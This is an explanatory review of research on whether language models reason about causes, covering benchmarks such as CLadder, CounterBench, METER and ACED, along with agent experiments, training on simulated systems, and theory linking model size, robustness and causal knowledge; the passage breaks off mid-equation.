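Much of the debate about language models concerns CLadder, a program released by Jin and colleagues in 2023 that generates yes/no questions at all three levels. It picks a causal graph (a diagram of what affects what), a set of probabilities and a type of question, then turns them into a short story and computes the right answer. In one question, an alarm rings 42% of the time for people who don't drink coffee and 66% of the time for people who do, and the task is to decide whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. Other versions use invented words, or relationships that defy common sense.

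The early scores were low. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) notes that GPT-4 got 62% and Meta's smaller LLaMA got 44%. Guessing would give 50%. Jin and colleagues warned that language models "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality".

In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models beat earlier methods on counterfactual questions. Some readers took results like this as a sign that causal reasoning emerges as models grow. Zhao, Yan and Hu caution in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) that CRASS, the test behind this finding, is simple. A typical question is what would have happened if one stated event had not occurred.

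Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, proposed that language models answer causal questions by repeating what people have written about causes. In their example, a scientist can work out from measurements on many mountains that higher altitude makes the air colder, while a language model can pick this up from Wikipedia. Text contains the results of people's experiments, so a model that predicts text well will repeat many true causal claims. It will also repeat false ones, which would explain why models answer some causal questions correctly and others wrongly.

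Both sides can agree that the models often give correct answers. Zečević and colleagues themselves define a model as "causal" with respect to a question if it knows the right causal fact, regardless of where it learned it. The two explanations make different predictions only for problems whose answers don't appear in any text. CLadder seems suited to testing this because it generates new numbers and states the relevant relationships in the question, but its everyday names let a model answer from what it has read. For example, a model that has read that smoking causes cancer can say yes without using the numbers.

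### Replacing the names with symbols

Yu and Zhou tested this by replacing names such as "smoking" and "cancer" with symbols such as $X_1$ and $X_2$. A model that works from the numbers in the question should do equally well on both versions, while one that relies on what it learned about smoking in training should do worse with the symbols. They used 1,500 CLadder questions, 500 from each level, and two other tests of causal reasoning about everyday events. The table gives average accuracy before and after the change.

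| Test | Models with 3.8B to 14B parameters | Models with 70B or more |
|---|---|---|
| CLadder, intervention questions | 61.8% → 54.2% | 64.2% → 57.5% |
| CRASS | 74.8% → 47.8% | 91.6% → 62.0% |
| e-CARE | 68.3% → 57.2% | 81.1% → 63.0% |

When familiar names were removed from CLadder's intervention questions, accuracy fell by 7.6 points for the smaller models and 6.7 for the larger ones, which range up to about a trillion parameters. The smaller models' accuracy fell most on topics where people have strong beliefs about causes, by 21.3 points for stories about vaccines and 12.1 for smoking, but it rose by 8.8 points for stories about water. Yu and Zhou conclude that the models show little evidence of causal reasoning without the familiar names, and that scale doesn't fix this.

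That conclusion applies only to models that answer immediately. On CLadder, the researchers read each answer from the first token, so the models could not write out their reasoning first. Few people could solve the drug problem without working through it either. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 lost only 3.2 points, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no readable answer.

The scores were also close to chance on the original intervention questions, where the larger models were 14.2 points above guessing and the smaller models were 11.8 points above. The larger models then lost 47% of their margin, while the smaller models lost 64%. By this measure size helped a little, but the margins are too small to be confident.

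On observation questions, the smaller models scored 50.8% before the change to symbols and 51.2% after it. Yu and Zhou take this as evidence that symbols do not make questions harder in general, but the models' accuracy was already at chance, so it had no room to fall. Their other check has the same weakness. The effect of symbols disappeared on the CLadder questions with invented words, but two of the five models gave nearly the same answer whatever the intervention question was. One answered "no" to all of them and the other answered "yes" to 92%.

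Some of the replacements also made the questions inconsistent. In the coffee problem, "drink" stays in the premises but "drinking" becomes a symbol, so the model has to say whether "$X_2$ coffee" makes the alarm more likely. In another example, freckles are $X_3$ in the figures and $X_2$ in the final question. Yu and Zhou chose these examples because the model's confidence fell most on them, so they may not be typical.

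The large losses on CRASS and e-CARE are weaker evidence about reasoning, because the researchers replaced every noun in these tests. Readers often can't answer a question about everyday events without knowing what the events involve.

### Patterns in CLadder's questions

Newer models score far higher on CLadder when they can reason first. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used the public program to generate 9,866 new questions. GPT-5.5 answered 81.4% correctly without written reasoning and 94.7% with it. It did about as well on the original questions with invented words (94.1%) and on those that defy common sense (95.2%), so invented words hardly affect this model. Size had a smaller effect. The open OLMo models, without any training on CLadder, scored 55.3% at 7 billion parameters and 63.9% at 32 billion.

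The researchers, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, doubt that the high scores reflect causal reasoning, because they found patterns in CLadder's questions that give away the answers. Many questions about a treatment's average effect list the outcome rate with and without the treatment, and a model can nearly always answer correctly by checking which rate is higher. That method would fail in the drug example, where the observed rates suggest the opposite of the drug's true effect, but CLadder rarely includes such cases.

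To test how high a score patterns alone could produce, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple program that combines the votes of many decision trees. They gave it only surface features, such as question length, certain phrases, and whether the first probability was larger than the second. It scored 86.8%.

Language models may have learned these patterns too, because copies of CLadder have circulated since 2023. The researchers trained four open models, ranging from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 16,000 CLadder questions, and all four scored above 94%. There is little direct evidence that commercial models trained on CLadder, but Clarke and colleagues cite a report by Maasch and others that OpenAI's o4-mini produced text in CLadder's style without being asked to. However, they also cite an analysis by Pacchiardi and others that ranked CLadder among the benchmarks least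 open to such shortcuts.

The team then deleted information that a correct calculation needs. Removing the causal graph and the background conditions lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Removing some or all of the necessary probabilities lowered it more, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

This shows that the questions contain other clues that models can use when the numbers are missing, but not that models depend on those clues when the numbers are present. Someone who could do the full calculation would also beat chance without the numbers, just by knowing that smoking tends to cause disease.

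Some of the team's own results are more consistent with calculation than with memorised patterns. The table compares the random forest with GPT-5.5 on all the questions and on three types of question.

| Questions | Random forest | GPT-5.5 without reasoning | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% |
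| Collider bias | 100% | 56.9% | 94.5% |

Counterfactual questions with fixed rules involve no probabilities. One such question states that blowing out a candle makes a room dark, and asks whether the room would be dark if nobody had blown out the candle. The random forest did no better than guessing on these questions, so the shortcuts it used elsewhere can't explain GPT-5.5's score of 94% on them. Written reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall score by 13 points. A memorised pattern should need no written reasoning, and the open models trained on CLadder used none.

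Collider bias arises when two unrelated things both contribute to a third. If looks and talent both help actors become famous, the two can be negatively correlated among famous actors even though neither affects the other. In CLadder, the right answer to such a question depends only on whether its wording contains a "not". A model that had learned CLadder's patterns should have learned this one easily, but even with reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 58.6% on these questions and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.7%. Exposure to CLadder may have helped the newer models, but it probably doesn't explain most of their success.

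Clarke and colleagues also found that tiny changes in wording could reverse an answer. GPT-5.2 always solved one problem, but almost always failed when they deleted "hard" from "hard-working". This test seems to have used the model without written reasoning. The model solved 75% of problems of this type without it and 99% with it, so the result may not apply when the model can reason.

### Why scores on CounterBench disagree

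Finally, Clarke and colleagues argue that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to a similar test, CounterBench. Every commercial model they tried scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 50.3%. But in *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured GPT-5.5 at 83.6% on the same benchmark, and their other five frontier models scored between 77% and 86%.

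The prompt probably explains much of this gap. Clarke and colleagues asked for a one-word answer. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) has 1,200 yes/no questions about chains of invented events, such as "Vank causes Praf", and asks whether the last event would occur if an earlier one had not. GPT-4o scored 52.8% with a plain prompt, 75.8% when told to extract the causal graph and work through the problem in steps, and 89.4% with a more detailed procedure and solved examples.

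The answer key adds to the problem because it uses "causes" to mean that the effect occurs whenever the cause does and never otherwise. In ordinary English, we can say that smoking causes cancer even though some people who never smoke get it. The questions rule out unmentioned causes, which supports the strict reading, but they don't state the rule. On the ordinary reading, many questions have no definite answer, and a model that gives the same answer every time will score 50%. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories.

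The solved examples in the longer prompt show how the strict rule works, so some of the improvement may come from learning what "causes" means in this test. Two doctoral students scored 97.75% on a sample of the questions, but they also had practice examples and detailed guidelines. One of the solved examples is impossible under the strict rule. In it, "pexu" always causes "kraz", yet an event that requires pexu without kraz occurs.

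CounterBench is therefore poor evidence that frontier models can't reason about causes. High scores on it don't show that they can, either, because a random forest using only surface features scored 79.1%, within the range of the frontier models Wang and colleagues tested.

### Causes and consequences in a passage

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of model sizes. Its benchmark has 4,145 short passages, each with one question at each level. For example, in a passage about a heart patient, the model has to say what cut off the blood supply, what will happen if doctors reopen the artery, and whether less heart muscle would have died if they had found the blockage earlier. Each question has five options, so guessing scores 20%. These are the results without solved examples or instructions to reason in steps.

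| | What caused it? | What if someone acts? | What if it had been otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64.5% | 31.3% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.3% | 64.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.0% | 67.5% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.3% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

Increasing Qwen3's size from 4 to 32 billion parameters hardly changed how well it identified stated causes, but raised its scores by 18 points on each of the other two levels of question. Those questions were only slightly harder for people, yet even the best models scored well below people on counterfactuals.

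Memory is less likely to explain the scores here than on CLadder. Li and colleagues kept a cause-and-effect pair only if three strong models agreed, without seeing the passage, that the two had no inherent causal link. This filter can't rule out memory completely, since the passages come largely from Wikipedia and news reports, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

Part of the gain with size may come from closer reading. When Qwen3 4B got a counterfactual question wrong, it chose an option with no support in the passage 37% of the time and one that contradicted the passage or the question 34% of the time. Pointing the model to the relevant parts of the text raised its accuracy on counterfactuals by 4.6 points. METER also uses "intervention" loosely. Its intervention questions are about the likely result of an action, and answering them seldom requires distinguishing between quantities like the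 58% and 70% recovery rates in the drug example.

Larger models also write better answers to open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Wang and colleagues collected 220 such questions. Half of an answer's score is the share of its causal links that its own text clearly supports, and the other half comes from a checklist for that question. Four models with 4 to 20 billion parameters scored between 40.8 and 44.4 out of 100, while six frontier models scored between 52.0 and 64.6. Within the smaller group, size mattered little, since Qwen3 8B beat the 4B model by less than a point. Nobody knows what would have happened in these scenarios, so the scores measure how coherent and complete an explanation is, rather than whether it predicts the outcome correctly.

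### Newly generated causal systems

Randomly generated problems come closest to testing whether models can reason about causal systems that no text describes. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses networks of ten yes/no variables with random connections and probabilities. The model receives a full description of the network and must calculate a probability, such as the chance that one variable is "yes" if someone sets another to "no". An answer counts as correct only if it is within one percentage point of the true value, so a random guess would succeed about 3% of the time. The researchers removed problems in which the intervention or observation made no measurable difference.

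Among Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, the larger ones reasoned much better. The 3B model tried to work through the probabilities but rarely succeeded. Lu and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct final answers. This helped the 7B and 32B models on observation and intervention questions and reduced errors such as confusing an intervention with an observation. The 3B model stopped writing out the calculation and gave only an answer.

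The researchers trained a copy of the 32B model on thousands of these problems to give the answer directly. The original model, which had no such training but could reason before answering, did better. This is hard to explain by learned patterns, because if patterns in the questions were enough, the trained copy should have scored higher.

The larger models also applied their training more broadly. Models usually did best on the level they had trained on, but the gap between that level and the others tended to shrink as size increased. Counterfactual questions remained difficult, and at every size, reinforcement learning on them gave worse results on new ones than training the model to answer directly.

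Suitable training can also help a small model. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) describes a 3B Qwen2.5 model trained on simulated causal systems. Its accuracy rose from 33.1% to 39.6% on a separate set of problems, which the researchers made by turning school mathematics questions into formal causal systems. Most of the improvement was on counterfactuals, where accuracy rose from 23.1% to 36.4%, while accuracy on interventions rose only from 14.1% to 15.8%.

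Model size doesn't reliably predict scores on causal questions across developers. In *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), researchers altered school problems to ask whether an outcome would still hold if a condition changed. On 50 of these problems, they checked whether each model's answers formed a consistent account of cause and effect. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was the most consistent. Llama models with 8 billion parameters were among the least consistent, and the 70B version did better. GPT-4 was also near the bottom, although it is far more capable than an 8B model on most tests.

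In all these generated problems, the question includes the causal relationships. Calculating correctly from given relationships is a different skill from working them out, which agents that run experiments have to do.

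## Can the strongest models find causes by experiment?

The strongest models can often find a single hidden cause by experiment, but they rarely repair a system with two. In an October 2026 test, the best model repaired about half of the faulty systems it investigated, barely more than a simple scripted procedure. Newer and more capable models do better, but size alone does not reliably predict which models succeed.

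Choosing experiments tests more skills than answering a set question does. A CLadder question names the cause and effect to compare and supplies the numbers, so a model can sometimes answer from the wording alone. An agent that runs experiments has to decide what to compare, collect the data, notice when the data are misleading and judge when there is enough evidence. Researchers test this in simulated systems whose full causal model is hidden from the agent. The simulation can calculate the result of any intervention, including those the agent never tried. Researchers can therefore check whether a better repair existed, which they couldn't be sure of in a real factory.

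### Repairing a failing system

In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) built 540 simulated systems, such as greenhouses, data centres and hospital wards, in which output has dropped. An agent can read 26 signals and adjust about 25 controls. A few controls act on the cause of the problem, while the rest relieve its symptoms, do harm or have no effect. In each of its 15 experiments, the agent either measures 400 units as they currently run or tries new settings on 400 fresh ones. It can also write code to analyse the results. At the end, it recommends a repair and explains what went wrong.

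In one greenhouse, the irrigation system waters the plants about 12 times a day, although the best rate is 25.6. The wrong rate deprives the plants of micronutrients, which damages their leaves and lowers the yield. The agent can't measure the nutrient problem, but it can measure dead leaf tissue, a marker of it. Three treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing the cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture are decoys that correlate with yield only because both differ between groups of plants. Correcting the irrigation raises a typical yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

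Knowing about plants doesn't help much, because the program assigns the controls' roles at random. In another greenhouse, irrigation might have no effect. The agent therefore has to experiment, but without the background knowledge that a real investigator would use.

In some systems, the correlation has the opposite sign from the causal effect. Suppose staff water struggling plants more often. The records would then link frequent watering with low yields, even if more water would help. An agent that trusts the correlation will water less, but it can learn whether more water helps by trying both more and less on new plants.

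The repair and the explanation get separate grades. If $U$ is the average true output under a given choice of settings, the grade for the repair is

$$B=\max\left(0,\ \frac{U(\text{recommended})-U(\text{no change})}{U(\text{best})-U(\text{no change})}\right),$$

and a repair passes if $B$ is at least 0.9. The best repair in the greenhouse adds 350 grams, so a passing one must add at least 315. The explanation passes if it scores at least 0.8 on average for naming a marker, identifying the decoys and stating which way each relevant control works. In the greenhouse, an agent that got everything right except for missing one of the two decoys would score $(1+0.5+1)/3=0.83$ and pass. With the wrong marker it would fail.

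### How often the repairs work

On 54 of the systems, GPT-6 Astra passed both grades in 43%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%, each averaged over three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all six models with public parameters stayed below 4%. Single runs vary a lot, with GPT-6.1 Sol passing both grades in 43%, 22% and 31% of these systems.

Repairs alone succeeded more often. The table shows the percentage of systems repaired for each of the nine kinds. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted all 540 systems once, while the GPT-6 models attempted the 54 systems three times.

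| What makes the system hard | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some signals correlate with output without affecting it | 53 | 61 | 61 |
| The records leave out some units | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| The correlation points the wrong way | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Only one control reaches the hidden cause | 65 | 83 | 61 |
| One control improves the reported output but not the true one | 72 | 78 | 72 |
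| The right control works only at a middle setting | 37 | 72 | 61 |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Two independent causes | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0 | 6 | 0 |

No model repaired more than 6% of either of the last two kinds of system, and GPT-6 Astra's 6% was one success in 18 attempts. When there were two causes, agents rarely recommended a repair for both. The subgroup systems also contain a second cause. In three of them, Claude Opus 5.5 identified exactly which subgroup to treat but left the other cause in place. A repair that removes one of two equally important causes still counts as a failure, even though it recovers about half of the lost output.

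GPT-6 Astra repaired 53% of the 54 systems on average. A scripted procedure with the same 15 experiments repaired 51%, a difference of about one system. The script records one batch of data and ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with output. It then tests the top three in both directions and searches for the best setting of the one or two that help most. On all 540 systems, the script repaired 52.8%, compared with 36.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. Correlations are misleading in many of these systems, but the script uses them only to choose which controls to test and relies on the experiment results for the rest. The script explained the problems poorly and repaired none of the systems in the last two rows.

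The script also had the advantage of working from all its data. At each turn the agents were given only their latest result and their own notes, though they could run code on the earlier data. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full history, its repair rate rose from 50% in its first run to 65%, well above the script's. The share of systems in which it passed both grades rose from 41% to 56%. Qwen3.8-27B also improved on that measure, from 4% to 19%, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 hardly changed. This suggests that part of the difficulty for some models is keeping track of evidence.

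*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tested how well agents reconstruct which variables affect which. Here too, a conventional algorithm scored higher (42.7%) than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (31.7%) and GPT-5.4 (22.9%). But randomly drawn diagrams scored 23.6%, and Deb and colleagues treat the results more as a check on their benchmark than as a verdict on the models.

### Where investigations stop

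The program can grade every setting an agent tries, so Chen and colleagues could see how far each investigation got. The table gives the percentage of systems in which a model reached each stage in its first run. A "lever" is a control that acts on the cause.

| Model | Tested a lever by itself | Tested it in the helpful direction | Tried a working repair | Recommended a working repair | Also explained the problem |
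|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 63 | 33 | 33 | 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 59 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43 | 35 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

The GPT-6 models nearly always found a lever and the right direction to move it. When they failed, they usually hadn't found the right setting or a necessary second control. Claude Opus 5.5 tested a lever in the helpful direction in fewer than half of the systems. Agents were much better at recognising success, and recommended a working repair 95% of the time once they had tried it. But they correctly explained only 55% of the working repairs they recommended.

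In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated the two skills more directly. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ready-made experimental results from 15 simulated systems and asked for the direct causes of an outcome. The model found exactly the right causes in 14 systems when each experiment had changed one variable and held the others fixed. It did so in 9 when the other variables had been free to respond, because it often failed to allow for indirect causes, which also changed the outcome. In another test, the model was given the causal diagram and had to design its own experiments to measure the effects, but it never held the other variables fixed.

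Liu and colleagues attribute 94.4% of the errors in their main set of systems to the design of experiments. That figure ignores what the agents could have learned from ordinary measurements, taken without intervening. The systems have no hidden variables, so an agent can also find the causes by statistical analysis of such measurements, and the agents had often collected enough data to do so. Counting what that analysis would have shown lowers the share to about 31%, so many of the errors came from failing to use data the agent already had.

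Agents also stop too early. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent changes the properties of one simulated crystal and then must predict the resonance frequency of another that follows the same laws. Both successful and failed runs left about half of the permitted experiments unused. Failed runs typically ended with a theory that contradicted the agent's own data. Making GPT-5-mini check its theory against its data before answering raised its accuracy from 48% to 60% on systems with four variables.

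### When someone else specifies the question

Many models score almost perfectly in the other half of ACED-Bench, where the question specifies what to compare. For example, an agent might be asked whether one variable affects another, though it still has to request its own data. On 50 yes/no questions of this kind, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost never repaired a failing system, scored between 96% and 100%, depending on how the researchers set up the agent. Nine of 17 models reached at least 96% in some set-up.

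GPT-6 Astra, the best model at repairs, scored from 62% to 94% on the yes/no questions. So the ranking changes in both directions, and success on one task only weakly predicts success on the other. The two halves differ in who chooses the question, but the systems behind the yes/no questions also have no hidden causes or misleading records, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

### Size, generation and reasoning

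Newer and stronger models lead in ACED-Bench, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' sizes, so the results can't show how much of the lead comes from size. Among models of known size, Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters repaired 15% of the systems, while the larger GPT-OSS with 120 billion repaired only 6%. The difference is only about five systems, and the two models come from different developers.

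A newer small model also beat an older large one in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fast and cheap model, found exactly the right causes in 91% of a harder set of systems, compared with 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The size of the gap is uncertain because each model faced only 11 systems, and not the same ones. Among the six models tested on a shared set of 15 systems, strong and weak models differed most clearly in whether they ran controlled experiments. Two models ran about ten per system, and the other four ran at most one.

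The comparison in *CausaLab* looks more favourable to scale. GPT-5.2 predicted the crystal's frequency correctly in 94% of systems with four variables and 64% of those with seven, compared with 48% and 16% for GPT-5-mini. But GPT-5.2 is also a later model and ran at a high reasoning setting, so size is only one possible reason for the difference.

A model could also predict well without finding the causes. Yang and colleagues scored each agent's causal diagram from 0 to 1, combining the share of its links that were real with the share of real links it included. On systems with six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted 92% of frequencies correctly when it could only observe, but its diagrams scored 0.47. When it could also experiment, it predicted 80% correctly and its diagrams scored 0.80.

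More reasoning helps in some tests and not in others. Qwen3.5's accuracy on the seven-variable crystals rose from 22% to 36% when it reasoned before acting, and its diagrams improved slightly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit for GPT-5.5 in *CausalGame*, where agents design drones after studying records of the drones that survived. In one scenario, a working antenna helps enemies find the drone, so most survivors have damaged antennas. An agent that responds by strengthening the antenna makes its drone less likely to survive. Across 14 scenarios, GPT-5.5's drones survived 66.8% of the time at its default reasoning setting, 67.8% at a higher one and 65.4% at the highest.

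Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 30 models in that test, reached 68.0%, while the best possible designs would survive 78% to 85% of the time. Two of the 14 scenarios, in which no model got above 35%, lowered the models' averages. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 74% in the other 12. The models' explanations were much worse than their designs. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning, so most of the good designs probably came from trial and error.

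### Training on simulated systems

Simulated systems can also be used for training, which can help a small model more than extra parameters do. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) used such systems to train the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that improved on causal versions of school problems. They had a language model write each system as a computer program, adding one variable at a time and giving the variables meaningless four-letter names. Running the program gives the exact answer to any question about an intervention or a counterfactual. The small model attempted thousands of these questions, and the researchers trained it further on its correct solutions, starting with two-variable systems and working up to eight variables.

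The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on new systems of the same kind and on systems about medicine, which the training did not include.

| Model | Meaningless names | Medical content |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 14.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | 39.2 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 22.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 25.8 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7 | 60.9 |

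On systems like those in its training, the small model far outperformed an untrained model more than twice its size and came close to GPT-5.5. On medical systems, it barely beat the larger Qwen2.5 model and did much worse than the newer Qwen3, so much of what it learned seems tied to the kind of system it practised on. A 7-billion-parameter model also improved about as much on systems it had written itself as on systems written by GPT-5, so this training doesn't require a stronger model to write the practice systems.

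These questions supply the causal model, so Astorga and colleagues did not test whether the training makes a model better at choosing experiments. Written instructions can change how a model experiments without any training. Liu and colleagues gave a five-step procedure to three models that had never run a controlled experiment, and all three began to run several per system. They then found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of systems. GPT-6 Astra, which ran controlled experiments without being told to, succeeded in every system.

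## Is there a theoretical reason why size, robustness and causal knowledge should go together?

There is a partial theoretical reason for size, robustness and causal knowledge to go together. One theorem shows that a model needs many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly, and another shows that an agent needs causal knowledge to adapt to a wide range of changes. Neither shows that making a model larger gives it robustness or causal knowledge, and the first probably doesn't apply to language model pretraining.

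### A minimum size for smooth models

A model is smooth if a small change in its input can change its output only a little. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change anywhere:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\max_{x\neq x'}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}.$$

If the constant is 2, an attacker has to move the input by at least 1 to change the output from −1 to 1. If it is 200, moving the input by 0.01 may be enough.

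Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on this constant. For a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ examples, each consisting of $d$ numbers and a label, the limit is roughly

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the amount of random noise in the labels, and $\epsilon$ is how far the model's average squared error on its training examples lies below $\sigma^2$. A model can get below $\sigma^2$ only by fitting some of the noise. Suppose there are $n = 10{,}000$ examples with $d = 100$ numbers each. Ignoring the factor $\epsilon/\sigma$, the limit is 10 for a model with 10,000 parameters and 1 for a model with a million. A model can fit the data with about $n$ parameters, but it needs about $nd$ to fit the data smoothly.

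The proof counts functions. Suppose the labels are coin flips, −1 or 1. Bubeck and Sellke assume isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs. This holds, for example, for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ then matches all $n$ random labels with a probability of at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family of models with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^{p}$ functions that differ noticeably, so the probability that any of them matches is at most about

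$$e^{p}\times e^{-nd/L^2}=e^{\,p-nd/L^2}.$$

This is tiny unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the limit above.

Enough parameters make a smooth fit possible, but they don't guarantee that training will find one. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) describes work by Bombari and others on random-features models, in which training adjusts only the last layer. These models stay fragile however many parameters they have, while another type becomes robust at about $nd$ parameters.

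A model can also fit its training data smoothly and be useless on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke show that $n(d+1)$ parameters are enough for a smooth fit to $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions. Their construction stores every example and places a smooth bump around it, with a height equal to the example's label. In high dimensions, nearly all new inputs are far from every stored example, so the model outputs zero for them. The law relates smoothness to error on the training data, and Bubeck and Sellke leave its connection to robust accuracy on new data as an open problem.

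They also compared the law with real image collections, a comparison they call highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits of 784 pixels each. They assumed an effective dimension of only 15 to 150 because neighbouring pixels vary together. This puts $nd$ between about 1 million and 10 million. In earlier experiments by Madry and others, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The law's rough prediction is closer to these results than the older rule of one parameter per example.

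Bubeck and Sellke predicted that a robust model for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the networks trained for this had 0.1 to 1 billion. Their prediction assumes an effective dimension in the thousands, but they also cite an estimate of about 40. With their figure of 14 million images, that estimate gives only 560 million parameters, so the networks of the time might already have been large enough.

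The required size also depends on how the data are distributed. Peter proved that the original limit still holds for data with more extreme values, but only if the number of parameters is not too large compared with the number of examples. Beyond that point, the guaranteed minimum number of parameters for a smooth fit can fall from about $nd$ to about $n\sqrt{d}$. With 14 million images and an effective dimension of 2,000, the minimum would fall from 28 billion to roughly 630 million. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption about the distribution almost entirely, and their version of the limit does not include the factor $d$.

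### Do language models meet the conditions?

Pretraining probably doesn't meet the conditions of Bubeck and Sellke's law, which limits the smoothness only of models that fit the noise in their training data. Text is noisy in the law's sense because several words could plausibly come next, and a model can get below the noise level only by memorising which word followed. At the upper ends of the ranges that Kaplan and colleagues studied, there were about 15 tokens per parameter, and a model trained once on that much text is unlikely to memorise most of it. Bubeck and Sellke note that developers could avoid the need for a large model by stopping training at the noise level.

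von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, are more optimistic. They argue that current language models are large enough to reach almost zero training loss, and that the law may help explain why such models still work on new data. This is hard to reconcile with training on many more tokens than parameters.

The main result of von Berg and colleagues does remove another obstacle, which is that a classifier's Lipschitz constant isn't meaningful because its answer jumps from one class to another. The constant for the scores behind the answer isn't meaningful either, because doubling every score doubles it without changing any answer. So the researchers measured the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different answer. Under similar assumptions, they proved that a classifier needs about $nd$ parameters to fit noisy data closely and keep this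 distance large. In their experiments on small images, wider networks had larger distances.

They consider this version well suited to transformers, the networks behind most language models, because the attention mechanism generally has no finite Lipschitz constant. Text still fits the theory poorly, because replacing one token shifts the input abruptly, and a harmless typo may shift it further than a "not" that reverses the meaning.

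Fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a small dataset, comes closer to the law's conditions, but almost every model is then large enough. With 20,000 examples and an effective dimension of 100, $nd$ is 2 million, while the smallest model that Howe and colleagues attacked had 7.6 million parameters. On those numbers, the law couldn't explain why size protected their models on some tasks and not on others.

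### Why an adaptable agent must know causes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent whose score depends on its decision and its environment. After being told that an intervention has changed the environment, the agent must choose well without further training. Its regret $\delta$ is the best possible average score minus its own average score.

Suppose the regret is small for every intervention in a very large set, which covers all the environment's variables and includes random mixtures of interventions. Richens and Everitt proved that an observer who knows the scoring rule can then reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's choices alone. If $P(v\mid c)$ is the true probability of a variable's value $v$ given its direct causes $c$, the reconstructed probability $P'$ satisfies

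$$|P'(v\mid c)-P(v\mid c)|\le\gamma(\delta),$$

where $\gamma(0)=0$ and $\gamma$ grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. An agent with no regret reveals the exact causal model. With some regret, weak causal links may be lost.

A small example with a barometer shows the idea of the proof. An agent scores 1 if it carries an umbrella in the rain or leaves it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. Let $r$ be the probability of rain when someone holds the barometer's needle down. The observer doesn't know $r$, which is really 30%, so the agent should leave the umbrella at home. The observer now announces a mixture. With probability $q$ someone holds the needle down and the weather takes its course, and otherwise someone makes it rain. Carrying the umbrella changes the expected score by

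$$q(2r-1)+(1-q),$$

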